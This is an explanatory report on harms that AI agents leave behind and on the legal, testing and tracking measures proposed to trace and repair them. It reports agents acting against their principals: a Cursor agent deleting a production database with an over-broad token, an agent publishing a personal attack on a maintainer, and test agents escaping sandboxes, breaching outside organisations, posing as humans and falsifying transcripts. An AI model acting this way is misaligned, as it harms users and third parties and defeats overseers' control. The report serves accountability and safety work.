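PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes. When a credential did not work, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took about nine seconds and removed the live database and the backups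 stored with it.

The agent had found the token for this on the user's computer. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the company had created the token only to manage its web domains. But Railway's tokens come in several types, and this one gave access to everything in the account.

The data was recovered, apparently in full, although Tom's Hardware reports that Railway at first seemed unable to recover it. Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*: the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable, and the separate disaster backups that the company keeps at another site survived.

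*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the restoration took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive and Crane were in contact. News reports usually say the disruption lasted 30 hours. It probably lasted somewhat longer, because Crane had already described 30 hours of disruption in a post on 25 April and announced the recovery the next day. During the disruption, PocketOS could not access the last three months of its customers' reservations.

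Railway waited 48 hours before erasing volumes deleted through its website, but the agent deleted this one through an older route for automated requests, which erased it immediately. This is a real example of Metere's point that the route can determine whether an action is reversible. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that route and to the deletion of backups.

### A personal attack on a matplotlib maintainer

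In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun sent a pull request to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code and had reserved this task for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a post on its own website (Willison, 2026). The roughly 1,100-word post accused Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping.

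The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. Its operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack appeared, then came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder, the operator apologised to Shambaugh and claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before publication.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes asking the operator to shut the agent down and asking GitHub not to delete the agent's account, to preserve a public record. The agent then became inactive on GitHub. As Shambaugh's request to GitHub shows, victims do not always want everything an agent published to be removed.

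Deleting the post would not have undone its effects on readers. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the case with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. Ars Technica withdrew the article, but a copy remains in a web archive.

Outsiders cannot check how much of this the agent did on its own, because the operator is anonymous and has not released full logs. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in, which Shambaugh considers good evidence that it was running autonomously. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without being told to, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

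The operator published the file that defined the agent's personality. It contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", but none to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared.

The agent ran in a sandbox with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking. This setup did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish anything.

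### The burden on maintainers

Even a pull request that a project rejects takes somebody's time. Matplotlib's volunteers have faced what PC Gamer calls a tidal wave of AI-generated code, some pasted in by people and some submitted by agents. That description is an impression rather than a count, and it does not show how much of the extra work comes from agents acting alone.

The matplotlib case shows the burden a single contribution can place on a maintainer. Shambaugh had found a possible improvement, measured its benefit and written instructions for a beginner, which took longer than making the change would have. The task was meant to teach a new contributor, so a finished solution from an agent was of little use. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was not worth making. Shambaugh also spent hours that day writing a public reply to the attack.

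The operator says that most of their messages to the agent were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The agent went on submitting code to other projects after the attack.

A rule that only humans may contribute saves maintainers from reviewing code written by agents, but they still have to recognise which code that is. MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an agent. The agent in AISI's test had used invented human names, which would have made the rule harder to apply.

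### Package names that do not exist

Language models sometimes invent package names. If an agent adds one to a project's list of dependencies, the name may stay there long after the run. At first it only causes an error, but a stranger can later register the name, and the project will then install whatever that person publishes.

Spracklen and colleagues measured how often this happens by putting about 40,000 programming questions to 16 models, as *PackMonitor* (2026) describes. The 576,000 resulting code samples contained 205,474 different invented names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026:

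| Study | Models | Share of package names that were invented |
|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | Commercial models from 2023–24 | 5.2% on average |
| Spracklen and colleagues | Open-source models from 2023–24 | 21.7% on average |
| *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* | Five leading models from 2025–26 | 3.6 to 5.0% |

The best model in the original study invented 3.59% of its package names, so the best models have not improved. The best open models have caught up, with DeepSeek V3.2 inventing 4.8%. Small models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, several of them very small, invented about 25% of the Python packages they named. Giving them retrieved reference material reduced this to 11.5%.

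The rates also depend on how researchers count errors. The same study found that treating Python's built-in modules as missing packages would have raised its figure from about 25% to 32%. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* corrected its earlier rates down by about a fifth, mainly because it had counted correct code as wrong when a package's name differed from the name programs use to load it.

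All five models in the study invented the same 104 names. The list of these names was accidentally public for about six months, and people registered one of them, compared with 24 of the 2,178 other invented names, or about 1% of each group. Publishing the list had no visible effect, but the study was too small to detect any but a large one. The median time to registration among the 24 was 89 days, so an operator who checked a project's dependencies when the run ended could easily have found nothing wrong.

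These studies tested models that wrote code but didn't try to install the packages it named. An agent that tries to install a package that doesn't exist gets an error and can correct the name, so agents probably leave invented names behind less often than these models did. However, if a stranger has already registered the invented name, the package installs without an error.

### Credentials in AI-assisted code

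Coding agents can also put passwords and keys into code that their users then publish. GitGuardian looked at public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub that listed Anthropic's Claude Code as a co-author. In 2025, 3.2% of them leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

Claude Code's rate varied widely around its yearly average. It peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 by December, about the same as the human rate. GitGuardian links the fall to the late September release of a better model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That may be right, but the users were also changing, as monthly commits with Claude Code grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December.

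For much of the year, Claude Code's commits were also about twice as long as human ones, so each had more chances to contain a secret. The comparison therefore does not show that the agent was more careless per line of code. GitGuardian adds that developers control what they publish, so a leak may be the user's mistake as much as the agent's.

Even at the human rate of 13 secrets per 1,000 commits, Claude Code's commits in December alone would have leaked about 28,000 secrets. Many of these could remain usable for years, because owners rarely revoke leaked keys.

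The files an agent keeps for its own use can leak credentials too. In early 2026, GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in public workspaces belonging to users of OpenClaw, the software that ran MJ Rathbun. One secret gave access to a healthcare company's entire internal documentation.

### Mistakes, overstepping and hijacking

These cases have different causes, which affect what an operator should look for afterwards:

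| Case | Cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invented package names | Mistake | The model was doing what the user asked but got a name wrong |
| Replit | Exceeding instructions | The agent changed live data during a freeze |
| PocketOS | Both | Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and it was wrong about what the deletion would affect |
| matplotlib | Unclear | The instructions were broad, and only the operator knows whether there were others |
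| The Nx attack of August 2025 | Hijacking | Malware gave its own instructions to AI tools on victims' computers |

If an agent made a mistake, the operator can look for the same error in other runs. If it exceeded its instructions, the operator also needs to check everything its credentials could reach, because it may have made changes unrelated to its task. If an outsider hijacked it, they may have copies of those credentials, so the operator has to revoke them even if nothing else seems to have changed.

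The agents' own explanations are weak evidence of why they acted as they did. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, the PocketOS agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Replit's agent said it had panicked. A model produces such explanations when asked, and they may not describe what led to the action. Replit's agent was also wrong about the rollback at around the same time, so its account of its motives deserves no more trust than what it said about the rollback.

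In other cases, a person makes the change on an agent's advice. ITPro also mentions an incident at Meta in which an engineer did this and exposed user data to other employees. A search of the agent's actions would not have found the change.

### Why these cases give no rate

The public learned about the Replit and PocketOS incidents because the victims, both company founders, wrote about them. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. A few days after the Replit incident, the engineer Vanlightly came across another, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent had deleted the files of a user who was trying it out. A company that quietly restores a backup has little reason to tell anyone, and a victim may not realise that an agent was responsible.

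ITPro quotes an expert at Check Point who believes many more incidents are going unnoticed inside companies. This is plausible, but Check Point sells security products and the expert gave no figures.

Public incident lists can misstate how much lasting damage agents cause. The OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), with an AI-generated summary that reports "significant data loss". The entry is dated 27 April, the day after Crane announced that the data had been recovered. The AI Incident Database also lists the event, so combining the two lists would count it twice.

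The monitor's entries also vary enormously in size. One entry covers the deletion of a single company's database. Another, *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), covers GitGuardian's statistics for a whole year, including nearly 29 million secrets leaked by humans and AI tools together.

Calculating a rate also requires the number of runs in which an agent could have caused the same kind of damage. News reports rarely cover uneventful runs, and the companies that sell agents do not publish how many runs had access to live data. Even a model's developer may see only part of an agent's work. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

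The studies of package names and leaked credentials do give rates, because they also counted harmless cases. But these rates are per package name or per commit, not per run. One long run can produce dozens of commits or none, so the rates cannot be converted into the chance that a run leaves something harmful behind.

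## Existing duties to report, notify and clean up

Most operators have no legal duty to report what their agents leave behind, which is one reason nobody can calculate how often agents leave something behind. The AI laws of the EU, California and New York apply to a small number of developers and mainly to very serious harm. Data-protection law covers much smaller incidents but puts the duty to report on whoever held the data, who may not know that an agent has been in their systems.

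These were the main reporting rules in early December 2026:

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline after finding out | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Originally due in August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay |
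| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and hardware | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | 24 hours, with more detail by 72 hours | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | In force since 11 September 2026 |
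| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an authority such as the police | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
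| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The organisation responsible for the data | Personal data breach | 72 hours | Data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | In force since 2018 |

### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its duties on providers, the companies that develop an AI system or model and place it on the EU market. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

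Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment, credit scoring or policing. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like these. The postponement would have little effect on coding agents, because ordinary programming is not on the list of high-risk uses.

Article 55 is more relevant. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their providers must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. A business that only uses such a model, as PocketOS did, has no duty under this article.

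The deadlines in days come from the general-purpose AI code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The five-day deadline applies to serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights. After the first report, a signatory sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

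The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI has signed the whole code. Reports go to the authorities, not the public, so outsiders cannot tell from a company's silence whether it has reported an incident.

Small lasting effects may not fit any of the code's categories. The Next Web gives the example of a dormant wiki that agents filled with posts. After confirming that incident, OpenAI said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web considers that statement too broad, since OpenAI has signed the code, but accepts that the code does not cover misalignment that causes no security incident and no measurable harm.

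The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the rules. A test in which an agent reaches the internet because somebody misconfigured the sandbox does not fit this definition well.

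In the Hugging Face incident, the exclusion could matter most for the internal research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI never intended to release that model. The argument for applying the exclusion to GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker, because OpenAI also sells that model.

### Malicious code and the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. Severe incidents under the Act include those that have put, or could put, malicious code into a product or onto its users' systems, which closely resembles what agents have attempted.

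If the maintainer in AISI's case had accepted the agent's pull request and a company had then shipped the infected code in a product, the company would today have to report this within 24 hours of finding out. The agent's operator would not have to, because the duty belongs to the product's manufacturer. A volunteer project that nobody supplies commercially has no manufacturer in this sense, and a package that an agent uploads during a test probably has none either.

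The Act's other trigger applies when a "malicious actor" has exploited a vulnerability without the system owner's permission. It is unclear whether an agent trying to finish a test counts as a malicious actor. This could matter to companies such as JFrog, whose Artifactory program had several flaws that nobody knew about until OpenAI's agents exploited them. OpenAI told JFrog about one of the flaws on 6 July, before the reporting duty existed. A manufacturer in the same position now would have to decide within a day whether to treat the agents as malicious actors.

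### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and gives further duties to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
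- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

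A malicious package that runs on 15 computers falls far below these thresholds. Mythos 5's deception in AISI's test would not meet the fourth definition either, because the agent deceived a GitHub maintainer, not Anthropic. The Hugging Face attack is a closer case because the agents got around OpenAI's controls. But someone would still have to judge whether they did so by deceiving OpenAI, and whether this showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

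OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which documents how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU code, leaves decisions about reporting incidents to an internal process. Staff first decide whether an event is an AI safety incident and how severe it is. They then investigate its cause and extent, and determine whether any law requires a report or whether other outside contact is advisable. The framework's risk assessments cover models that OpenAI has released and, only in some cases, models it uses internally.

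New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. The main difference in reporting is New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours. Most of the lasting effects that agents have caused so far would be too small to fall under either state's rules.

### Data breaches that nobody intended

The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes accidental as well as unlawful destruction, alteration, disclosure and access, so it doesn't matter whether a person intended the breach. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user email addresses and deleted an account, which would have been a personal data breach if the GDPR applied to that company. The company would then have had to notify its data protection authority unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

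California's breach law covers a narrower range of data. An email address counts only when combined with a password or other information that gives access to the account. Since January 2026, a business has had to tell affected residents within 30 days of discovering a breach.

Both deadlines begin when the organisation that held the data finds out about the breach, and neither law clearly requires an operator to tell an unrelated organisation that its agent broke in. A breach may therefore go unreported if only the operator knows about it. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions, so without its message they might never have notified anyone.

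An operator may have its own data-protection duties if its agent brings back personal data. Under the GDPR, keeping the data in a log counts as processing, which requires a legal basis, and people can ask for unlawfully processed data to be erased. But the operator may need the log to work out what the agent did. The GDPR partly allows for this, since the right to erasure does not cover data needed for legal claims.

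### Computer-misuse law and intent

Computer misuse laws depend much more on what a person intended or knew. Under the main US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors must generally prove that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires proof that a person intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. An agent is not a legal person, so a prosecutor would have to prove the intent of someone at the operator. Testers who believed a sandbox was sealed intended the agent to attack only the practice machines inside it.

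The closest precedent is probably the Morris worm. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the internet faster than he had planned and made many computers unusable. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access but not that he intended the damage.

An operator that runs a misconfigured test can argue that it did not intend even to access outside systems. That would be much harder to argue if staff had seen agents entering those systems and let them continue.

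The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says that US federal and state computer trespass laws may be relevant to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In the firm's view, whether an agent understood that its target was real could affect how investigators judge whether the operator should have foreseen the harm and supervised the agent better, but it does not by itself settle any legal question of intent.

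Lowenstein Sandler suggests that breach of contract may be the most immediate legal issue in AISI's case. The agent had broken GitHub's terms of service, and GitHub suspended the agent's account. A platform can do this without establishing anyone's intent, but its terms protect only its own service, not someone who received a malicious file from the agent by email.

Victims can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. The loss can include the cost of investigating and of restoring data and systems, which makes this one of the few existing laws that deal directly with cleanup costs. However, the victim must prove a violation, including intent, and cannot use this law to sue over negligent software design. If the harm was accidental, an ordinary negligence claim may be the better option.

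### Rules that require repair

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require critical safety incidents to be reported, but they don't require anyone to repair the effects. The EU's rules go further, but the additional duties are mostly to repair the product or protect its users.

The provider of a high-risk AI system must investigate a serious incident and take corrective action. The Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. These duties and powers would help prevent a second incident, but they are not designed to get a malicious file removed from a third party's server.

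Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must tell affected users about a severe incident and, where necessary, what they can do about it. From December 2027, it must also fix vulnerabilities without delay while it supports a product. If somebody else's agent planted malicious code in the product, the manufacturer would be the one repairing the damage.

The GDPR requires a breach notification to describe what the organisation has done or plans to do to limit the harm. Organisations must also be able to restore access to personal data promptly after a technical incident. These duties fall on whoever was already responsible for the data.

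The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, lets individuals claim compensation when defective software destroys or corrupts their data. It applies only to products that reach the market after that date. It also excludes data used for professional purposes, so a business in PocketOS's position could not use it to recover the cost of a lost reservation database.

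Repairing too quickly can also conflict with the duty to report. The provider of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect a later investigation into the cause. In other cases, an operator can avoid a similar problem by copying the evidence before removing it, as OpenAI did with the files in the Organization 1 account.

None of the six rules in the table requires an agent's operator to list everything the agent left on other people's systems, remove it and confirm that it is gone.

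### How human penetration testers clean up

Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, have long followed rules on reporting, notification and cleanup. In 2008, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115) as guidance for federal agencies. Private companies can adopt it by writing it into a contract.

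Before a security test, the client and the testers agree on rules of engagement that specify which systems the testers may attack, which methods they may use and what happens if something goes wrong. NIST's template also has a place to state whether testers may install, create or change files on the target, and what they must do with those files when the test ends. During the test, the testers log each action with its time, target, tool and command.

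The Penetration Testing Execution Standard, written by security professionals for their own field, has more detailed instructions for cleaning up after a test. Testers delete the programs, scripts and temporary files they put on a system, close any accounts they created, remove backdoors and restore changed settings to their original values. Until then, any method they use to get back into a system must require authentication, such as a login, so that strangers cannot use it.

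Under guidance from the payment-card industry's standards council, testers should tell the client about every change they made, including new accounts and installed tools, so that the client can remove whatever the testers cannot.

Several of the agents' actions would have broken these rules even inside an authorised test. In the January incident, for example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 changed a machine's settings to make it easier to enter. A human tester would have had to prevent other people from getting in the same way, record the change and reverse it at the end of the test.

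Unlike a penetration tester's client, a stranger whose server an agent has entered has not consented to the access. If the operator logged back in to delete a script its agent had left, it would knowingly be entering without permission. The operator can close the accounts it controls and withdraw its own uploads, but it has to give the owner an exact list of everything else and offer to help. A complete record is therefore even more important when an agent has strayed than in an ordinary penetration test.

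### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic published practices for organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. It had asked every such organisation to commit to them, and it also follows them internally. The practices apply in full when a partner runs cybersecurity tests with its own sandboxes or agents. They do not apply to ordinary customers using models with safeguards.

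The first practice is isolation. By default, a test runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access and no outside connection except to the model. The tester keeps the keys for that connection outside the sandbox and verifies the configuration before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its scope.

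Before the first run, the tester has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. The model has instructions to stop and report if it escapes. The tester also confirms that the exercise has a solution.

Every prompt must state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. Anthropic wants testers to write the boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. Such an instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open by mistake, whereas the claim in Anthropic's earlier prompts became false.

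Finally, a monitor checks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic against the scope during the run. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

These practices cover the first part of a penetration test well, and the monitoring could supply much of the record. But the list does not include identifying what a run left outside the sandbox, removing it, or telling the people affected. This omission matters more when a run is ended early, because the agent may already have published something before the monitor reacts.

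Anthropic's later publications do not appear to have added such an item. On 9 September, Anthropic summarised its new monitoring, stronger test environments and requirements for partners, and referred readers back to the August post. It also announced a regular process for publishing findings about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it would report and when. That process could make more incidents public, but it would not by itself remove any artefacts.

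Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) recommends how to design, run and report tests. It focuses on whether a test accurately measures a model's tendency to cause harm, and none of its main headings concerns clean-up. Anthropic had also promised separate practices for partners who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, and a clean-up rule could fit naturally there.

Outside evaluators might eventually check such work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. If Anthropic kept a list of what it had removed, an evaluator with this access could compare that list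 with an agent's log.

### Changes at AISI and OpenAI

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access in a test, which used to be the default. It is adding detailed network controls to its practice environments, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It is also auditing older evaluations for similar behaviour. AISI carried out a joint clean-up with GitHub, but its published lessons do not include a standard clean-up procedure.

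Communication between testers and developers was slower than the clean-up. According to a statement OpenAI (2026) made on 4 August, AISI detected the activity on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol's part in it until 3 August. Deadlines under the EU code start when the model's provider becomes aware of an incident, so if an outside tester is slow to tell the provider, the report is postponed without anyone missing a deadline.

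OpenAI's statement also shows why a test needs an inventory. Sol had registered accounts with outside services and exposed a server in its own sandbox, which held attack code, to the internet. Ending the evaluation removed the server but would not have closed the accounts, and OpenAI did not say whether anyone had closed them.

In the same statement, OpenAI promised to review its rules for outside testing, including how testers handle credentials and how they notify others of incidents. Irregular, which had built the misconfigured tests, was preparing a white paper on running such tests safely.

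In its August technical report, OpenAI set out a new response plan for its own tests. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. OpenAI calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

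The plan also adds a procedure for misalignment to the company's existing incident response. OpenAI will define which behaviours require escalation, which teams must take part, and who can decide to stop a run, isolate systems or restore them. It will also make someone responsible for coordinating notices to affected parties "where appropriate". The procedure comes closer to a clean-up duty than Anthropic's list does, but it has no step for listing and removing what agents left on other people's systems.

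Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* on 16 September that OpenAI was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to document the risks before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The document's early guidelines include a part on investigating misalignment incidents.

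Operators could start with an exercise that Lowenstein Sandler recommends to companies using agents. They choose one important task and try to establish, from records alone, which credentials the agent used, which outside systems and people it contacted, and which of those records it could have edited. They also check which records would still exist after 90 days. Ninety days would have been too short for Anthropic's January intrusion, which the company discovered about seven months later.

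## Proposals for tracking agents' actions and assigning the cost of repair

Someone who finds a malicious package or a fake account often cannot tell whether an agent made it, let alone whose agent it was. They then have nobody to ask what else the agent did or to charge for the repair. Researchers proposed several remedies before 2026, and the recorded incidents now give some idea of how much each would have helped.

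### Identifying an agent and the person behind it

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate ID for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, so that people know whom to investigate after an incident. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) suggests including an agent's ID in the header of each request it makes to another company's service. The ID might reveal only that some agent made the request, or it might lead to an "agent card" listing the agent's developer, user, tools and goals. The deployer, the company that serves the agent or its model to users, would attach the ID because it already sees everything the agent sends.

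*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it for a good reason, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

Identity binding would have helped most in the matplotlib case. Scott Shambaugh knew that an agent had written the attack but could not contact its operator, who kept it running for six more days. An intermediary could have passed on a complaint on the first day. After Hugging Face disclosed its incident, it took four days to discover that OpenAI's agents were responsible. IDs might have shortened the delay, but the agents worked through relays and other people's accounts, which would probably not have passed the IDs on.

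An agent that steals or invents an account carries no ID. Mythos 5 posed as an ordinary user on PyPI and GitHub. The *Visibility* paper by Chan and colleagues suggests that services could refuse risky requests without an ID, or demand proof that a human is making them. It concedes that an agent might forge identity documents or steal real ones.

Even a weaker check slowed the PyPI run. According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic's Claude breached 3 orgs, uploaded PyPI malware during tests* (2026), the model never obtained the phone number it needed to get an email address, but it eventually found an email provider that didn't require one. The search took so long that a monitor would have had plenty of time to stop the run, but nobody was monitoring it.

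IDs also create risks. Attackers could steal them, or use a leaked record of which services an agent often uses to choose where to plant hostile instructions. Certifiers may also vet agents poorly. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, which often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them. One study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

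IDs also work only if many services recognise them. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (November 2025) judged it too early to tell whether such schemes would be effective or practical at scale.

Duties on deployers also miss people who download an open model and run it themselves. In the *Visibility* paper, Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could ask large customers to prove that their agents carry IDs. For smaller operators, they suggest free software for adding an ID, modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates. But a cloud company would be much less likely to notice one agent than a thousand, and one agent was enough to cause harm in the matplotlib case. An operator who wants to stay anonymous would also have no reason to use the free software.

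### Reports from people who encounter an agent

Reports from outsiders can reveal agents that no deployer is watching. The 2025 *Infrastructure* paper proposes a system in which people and other agents could report incidents, with filters for false reports and a way to respond to real ones. The public incident databases at the time accepted reports, but no government or company had committed to acting on them.

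Outsiders noticed the most serious cases first. A student warned about the pull request from AISI's agent before AISI knew of it, and Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its own systems. A reporting system could have forwarded the student's warning to AISI, but only if the agent's account had an ID linking it to AISI.

Agents can also write convincing false reports. AISI's agent posted a fake bug report and then a fake review from a second account. Chan and colleagues suggest checking the identity of whoever files a report. This would exclude some invented people but might also discourage real witnesses who want to stay anonymous.

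Databases of AI incidents were not designed to help with clean-up. The AI Incident Database has separate entries for the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, with news articles attached. Someone checking a company's computers for a malicious package needs its name and version, which databases of malicious packages list in a standard format. A report on an incident involving an agent could include the same fields, along with any accounts and keys involved.

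### Activity logs

An activity log records what an agent receives and does. *Visibility* proposes that both deployers and the services agents use keep these logs. The deployer's log would show how one action led to the next, and the service's would show what changed there.

Chan and colleagues set no fixed period for keeping logs, but they argue that logs may have to be kept long after the agent stops running, since some effects appear late and a user may start a second agent that continues the first one's work. Google's "no-logging" option for business customers kept records for 72 hours at the time, whereas Anthropic took about seven months to find its January intrusion.

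*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that every agent in an organisation have a named human owner who is accountable in practice as well as on paper. It also proposes tamper-evident logs, which let anyone see whether an entry has changed since the system wrote it. Such logs would help with the transcripts that OpenAI's agents falsified only if the agents altered them after they were recorded.

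A tamper-evident log does not help if an entry was wrong when it was written. AISI's agent described real people as personas in its summaries, and such a log would have preserved that mistake. The best check is a second log that the agent cannot write to. For example, Anthropic twice changed its figure for how long its package was on PyPI, and PyPI's records are better evidence of that than the agent's transcript.

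Full logs also expose private data. If an agent handles someone's email and files, governments or deployers could use its log to surveil that person. *Visibility* proposes limiting access so that most investigators would receive only totals or entries without names. To see identifiable records, they would have to show a compelling need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator.

Cleaning up after an agent requires much less than a full log. To remove what the agents had left, PyPI and GitHub needed the names of packages, accounts and pull requests, but not the agents' reasoning or the contents of anybody's inbox. An operator could keep a short list of the changes an agent made to outside systems for years and delete the rest of the log sooner, although it would then lose the evidence of why the agent made them.

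### Records that lead to a repair

A list of changes is most useful if it also shows which changes share a cause. Ding and colleagues want every outside effect to have a handle, a reference to the internal records that led the agent to cause it. If one of those records turns out to be false, the operator can use the handles to find a limited set of effects that need repair.

In AISI's case, the agent mistook a real project for part of its exercise. That mistake led to its pull request, fake bug report, emails and file transfers. With handles, AISI could have looked up the mistake and found all these actions at once, instead of scanning the runs and reviewing them by hand. Handles might also have helped OpenAI trace the administrator accounts that its agents created.

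The operator would have to keep these records for as long as an effect might need repair, which for a leaked key could be years. Few existing systems keep anything like these records. MemLineage, one of the exceptions, records which of an agent's memories came from which others and refuses actions that rest on untrusted outside sources. Only 72 of the 435 works in the survey deal with an agent's authority to act, and Ding and colleagues found almost nothing on auditing which credential allowed which side effect. That gap matters when many agents share one login, as they did at OpenAI.

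Records that nobody can remove also conflict with the right to have personal data erased, and Ding and colleagues consider this conflict unresolved.

An operator can use handles to identify what to repair, but the owner of the affected system still has to make the repair possible. The *Infrastructure* paper therefore proposes that services build rollback into their own systems, as banks have done for fraudulent payments. Railway, for example, waits before erasing deleted storage. Unlike an ID, rollback can help even if only one service offers it.

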